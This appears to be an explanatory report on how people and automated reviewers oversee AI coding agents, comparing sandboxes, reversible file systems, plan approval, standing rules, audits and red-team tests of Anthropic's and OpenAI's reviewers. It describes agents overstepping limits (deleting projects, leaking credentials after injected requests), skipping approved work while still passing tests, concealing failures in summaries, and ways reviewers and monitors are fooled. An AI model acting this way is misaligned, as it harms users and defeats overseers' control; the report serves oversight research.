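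This argument depends on what the agency would have done without the duty. If it would have dropped the algorithm, the reviewer has helped keep a bad system in use. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a poor reviewer may catch a few errors. Green's remedy addresses both possibilities by putting the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case for public review before adopting the system. Few current rules require that evidence. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can.

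In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator may have had little control over what went wrong. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

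An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators blamed her inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

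Stephan's case partly fits the same pattern. When GMAC suspended foreclosures in 23 states, the trade publication National Mortgage Professional ran the company's announcement under the headline *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010). The headline put the fault on one employee, although Stephan had testified that he was following GMAC's own procedures. But he wasn't the only one held responsible, since GMAC's parent company had to join the 2012 settlement.

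His case is also the best argument for keeping a named reviewer. Because the law required a particular person to swear to the facts, a borrower's lawyer could put that person under oath and ask what he had read. The patient in the Cigna case became suspicious after reading a denial letter with a doctor's name on it, and the company's records showed that the doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. The duty to review failed in both cases, but outsiders could expose the failure because it left a reviewer's name and a count of decisions, which a fully automatic denial might not have left.

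A reviewer with real authority can also stop a system in situations its designers didn't foresee. That benefit disappears if stopping the system would put the reviewer's job at risk, or if the action finishes before they can intervene. It is therefore a stronger reason to require approval for slow, serious decisions than for every shell command.

### Duties that a regulator could measure

Words such as "effective" and "meaningful" are open to dispute after something has gone wrong. The mortgage settlements show how hard it is to be more specific. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), from a later court judgment involving the servicer Ocwen, requires enough staff and "reasonable time" to verify documents, but does not set a number of minutes. It also bans pay that rewards haste, but this would not have affected Stephan, whose pay did not depend on how much he signed. The monitor's tests were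 more concrete, setting maximum error rates on more than 30 measures of the servicers' work.

US law sets a numerical caseload limit for one kind of reviewer. Laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must spread them over at least eight hours. At the limit, this gives them an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Each laboratory must set lower personal limits where an examiner's performance calls for them, and must recheck at least 10% of the slides that examiners pass as normal. The work resembles approving an AI agent's actions in that most slides are harmless and a miss can be very serious.

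A limit for agent approvals would need its own evidence. With the clearest prompts in the November experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds per decision, which would allow about 870 decisions in an eight-hour day without breaks. Nobody has shown that a person can review close to that many well. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum time by waiting without reading. A minimum would be more useful for exposing sham reviews, because no doctor can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

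Planted test cases directly measure how well people review. Laboratory staff who examine cervical smears must take regular tests on slides with known answers, though they know they are being tested. Airport security comes closer to a hidden test, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. EU rules set standards for this software.

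A similar rule for agents could give each reviewer 20 harmless test prompts a month. A reviewer with a 14% catch rate would stop about three and one with a 90% catch rate about 18, which is enough to tell a careless reviewer from a careful one. An outside body would need to write or check the tests, because a company that designs its own has a reason to make them easy.

Since 2026, US federal rules have required many insurers, including those that run Medicare's private plans, to publish how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance and how often they reverse a refusal on appeal. The rules don't cover refusals to pay after treatment, the kind that Cigna's doctors signed in batches. Reversals are also a poor measure of error if, as Cigna expected, only one patient in 20 appeals.

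None of the four rules in the table requires a minimum review time, a caseload limit, planted tests or published denial rates for people who approve an agent's actions. Denial rates would be the easiest of these to publish, but they would reveal little about the catch rate unless the company also published the results of planted tests.

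## What can replace approval of each action, and how well does it work?

A company that stops approving each action can limit what the agent can reach, make its actions reversible, approve a plan once, set standing rules, use an automated reviewer, or audit a sample of actions afterwards. Each method leaves some work for people and misses different failures, so most products combine several.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

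A sandbox works without anyone judging each action. Anthropic's version lets Claude Code change files only in chosen folders and contact only approved servers. It needs both limits because an agent with open network access could send out any password it could read, and one that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%.

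Someone still has to set the sandbox's boundary and keep it up to date. If the boundary is too tight, it blocks test suites and builds. In some of the incidents collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the software offered to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends small adjustments instead, such as allowing access to one more folder or allowing `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests.

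A sandbox doesn't check whether the user wants the actions it permits. The agent can still delete project files that it is allowed to edit, or send data to an approved address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which the sandbox worked as designed, but files still reached an outsider's account through an address that the product needed in order to run.

Narrow permissions can prevent some of these failures, because an agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked routine. The agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request would have had little reason to object, because the request came from the user.

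### Making actions reversible

If people can undo an action, they can judge it by its results. But in the file incidents where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent sees a summary after each command and can undo changes, and the user accepts or discards the remaining ones at the end. The researchers prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage itself in eight projects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job and left the changes for the user to accept or discard. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one.

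On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut interactions with the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate. But a program played the user, so the tests don't show whether a person would have spotted the three remaining problems. The 11 projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, and the changes from a full day's work would be much harder to review.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, added an automated review before the final decision. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, records what changed, and shows the effects to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. This helps because a command's effects can be very hard to predict from its text. For example, `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a file the command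 reads.

On 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, agents caused harm in 6.7% with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the 14.8% does not measure Anthropic's own product. In a fairer comparison that changed only the method of review and kept Claude Code and both models the same, Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, Caper reduced it from 62.7% to 6.9%.

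Neither system can take back an email, a payment or a leaked password. On the same 682 tasks, YoloFS ended with about as much harm as no approval (21.2%), partly because agents had already sent out credentials. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network, which would also stop work that needs it. A malicious program could also behave well during the trial run and do damage later, and the benchmarks included no attacker who tried this.

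### Approving a plan once

People may skim plans as well as prompts. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

Felder and colleagues then had 16 developers review plans both in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and in Waypoint, a tool that highlights the agent's assumptions and lets the reviewer comment on each part. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Agents later followed 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. The two sets of commitments differed, so the tool may not explain the whole gap, but the results for ordinary plans show that an agent may not do what the user approved.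 In one case, the agent skipped the planned web and mobile changes, but its work still passed every test of the requested feature.

Better plans can also increase trust more than they increase understanding. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, but they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a related problem among 248 people who used an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Plausible plans misled participants into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Their involvement helped to repair poor plans, but it also added mental effort and sometimes made plans worse.

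Even a careful reader can't tell from a plan what a script will do, or which of two similar databases the agent will pick an hour later.

### Setting standing rules

A standing rule takes effort to write and to update when circumstances change. People in Yan's experiment undermined their own rules by choosing "ask me first" and then approving most of the requests.

Rules that match the text of commands can also fail when an agent performs the same action another way. A ban on `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* recommends attaching rules to files and folders instead, so that the rules apply whatever command the agent uses.

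Fixed rules can also be too strict for a legitimate task. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Rules therefore work best for blocking actions that hardly anyone would want. For example, Anthropic designed its automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. To do either, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

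### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can judge actions that no one anticipated in a rule. In the March 2026 design that Anthropic describes, an action could take one of three routes:

1. Reading and searching ran without review, as did anything covered by a narrow allow rule.
2. Edits inside the project folder also ran without review, because users could check and reverse them through version control.
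3. Everything else went to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer worked in two stages. A fast first stage returned only "block" or "allow" and leaned towards blocking. If it returned "block", a second stage reasoned about the same information before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower second stage ran only occasionally.

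| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic accepted this to reduce interruptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates the reviewer would stop about eight of them, miss two and block 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be correct. But a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and looks for a safer method. Claude Code asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

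The 17% could understate the problem because the 52 actions leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. They came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite shared project history.

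The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer may not know where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't check whether that job belongs to the user.

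### What outside testing showed in August 2026

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

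Some of the improvement came on attacks Anthropic had seen, so the attacks Apollo withheld are a better test. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is the miss rate in normal use.

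A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approval switched off, so the auto mode result is mostly evidence that the models themselves resisted the attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so OpenAI's safeguards made a much larger measurable difference.

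Anthropic commissioned these tests. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any automated reviewer could stop a seemingly normal software package from stealing data. He prefers to deny the agent access to harmful tools and sensitive data.

### Why 2.4% against 6.3% is weak evidence

Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Serious harm scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm was also less common in auto mode at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

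The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions and 20 of them contained serious harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Total sessions flagged | 317 | 833 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

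Both modes are equally safe in this example, but auto mode looks much safer because the system flagged more of its harmless sessions. That could happen if auto-mode sessions were longer and contained more actions that looked suspicious. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, and the published figures would then understate auto mode's advantage.

The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A trial would avoid these selection problems if it assigned modes at random, instead of letting users choose, and counted harm across all sessions.

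### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval. In the illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, it reviewed 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

The snapshot shows how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI measured the 90.3% catch rate for overreach on synthetic cases rather than this snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In human and automated testing, the reviewer wrongly approved some actions. It also never receives harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, and the researchers don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

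Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can see what the agent's tools returned, and it can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more information about what an action will affect, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the tool results.

### Rules that exist only in the user's head

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when users' requests were vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, without saying whose files they could delete. The answer key allowed them to delete only the user's own. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that the answer key did not allow.

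These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test was deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing rules and showed the reviewers the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed with the original request | Missed with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|
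| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no actions that went too far in 384 attempts. More powerful reviewing models did not reliably help when the rules were missing.

Human approval has a real advantage here, because a user who asked for a cleanup knows whether they meant everyone's files. They could refuse the action if they read the prompt and it showed who owned the files. Stating the rule at the start would use the same knowledge with far less effort. But Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, and real users will forget to state some.

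Hiding tool results from reviewers also made them miss more of the actions that went too far. In a version of the test that stated the rules, they missed 9% of these actions when they couldn't see tool results and 2% when they could.

### Auditing a sample afterwards

An audit takes no time while the agent works, but random samples seldom catch rare failures. The same is true of audits of closed security alerts. If 1 in 1,000 approved actions is harmful, an auditor must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. At 33 seconds each, that would take more than 27 hours. Auditors can save time by starting with irreversible actions and with sessions in which the agent kept trying after a denial. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw record, which could expose a failure the agent had concealed.

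Audits can miss a leak even when the record is complete, because a transfer that an attacker caused may look like any other authorised request. An AI system can also review the finished code, but *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises against making that review the only condition for release.

### The case for repairing human review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people review badly because developers and employers have given them poor conditions for it, and that those conditions should change. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users may teach agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make later reviews worse. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

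Their paper collects remedies from research on other kinds of automation, and the evidence for these remedies is uneven. The paper does not test them on people approving agents' actions.

**Better displays** have the most direct support, from the November experiment in which more informative prompts raised the catch rate.

**Deliberate friction** changed what clinicians ordered in the Philadelphia drug trial but also delayed treatment that some patients needed. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so vendors may hesitate to add friction.

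**Breaks and rotation** helped in Mackworth's experiments on long watches. They would probably help less for people reviewing a coding agent's commands, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

**Training** has mixed support because Parasuraman and Manzey doubt that practice and instructions help. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, which addresses loss of skill but not inattention.

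They suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want limits on what agents can do alone, automated checks and fewer decisions for people, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They disagree mainly about whether people can remain able to do that review after they stop taking part in the routine work. No one has yet tested this over months of using agents.

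### Which of ten actions still need a person?

A company can sort actions by how easy they are to undo and how much harm a mistake would cause. The ratings below are judgements for an imaginary software company with a sandbox and an automated reviewer.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | Yes | Minor | Sandbox |
| Edit a source file | Yes, from version history | Minor | Code review later |
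| Delete a folder of temporary build files | Yes, by rebuilding | Minor | Snapshot beforehand |
| Post a progress update to the team | Not once people have read it | Minor | Automated reviewer, occasional audit |
| Install a package the project already lists | Usually | Moderate | Sandbox and automated reviewer |
| Restart a shared test server | Yes, but colleagues lose time | Moderate | Automated reviewer, with the permitted servers stated |
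| Delete old branches on a shared server | Only if someone has a copy | Serious | **Person**, who sees the list of branches |
| Email a customer about a bill | No | Serious | **Person**, who sees the message and recipient |
| Send passwords to an outside service | No | Severe | Standing rule that always blocks it |
| Change the structure of a live customer database | Only from a backup, losing recent data | Severe | **Person** who did not start the task, after a backup |

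Three of the ten actions go to a person for review. The progress update doesn't, although no one can take it back, because a mistake in it would do little harm. The action involving passwords doesn't either, because the answer should always be no, so a reviewer could only add mistakes.

Suppose those three kinds make up 20 of 10,000 actions. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, compared with more than six hours to review all 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot at 33 seconds each.

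The allocation fails if the software puts an action in the wrong row. In one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, again with the OpenAI model as reviewer, let it run. A safer design would keep the live database's password out of ordinary sessions, so the agent would have to ask a person for access before changing anything there, even if the command looked routine.
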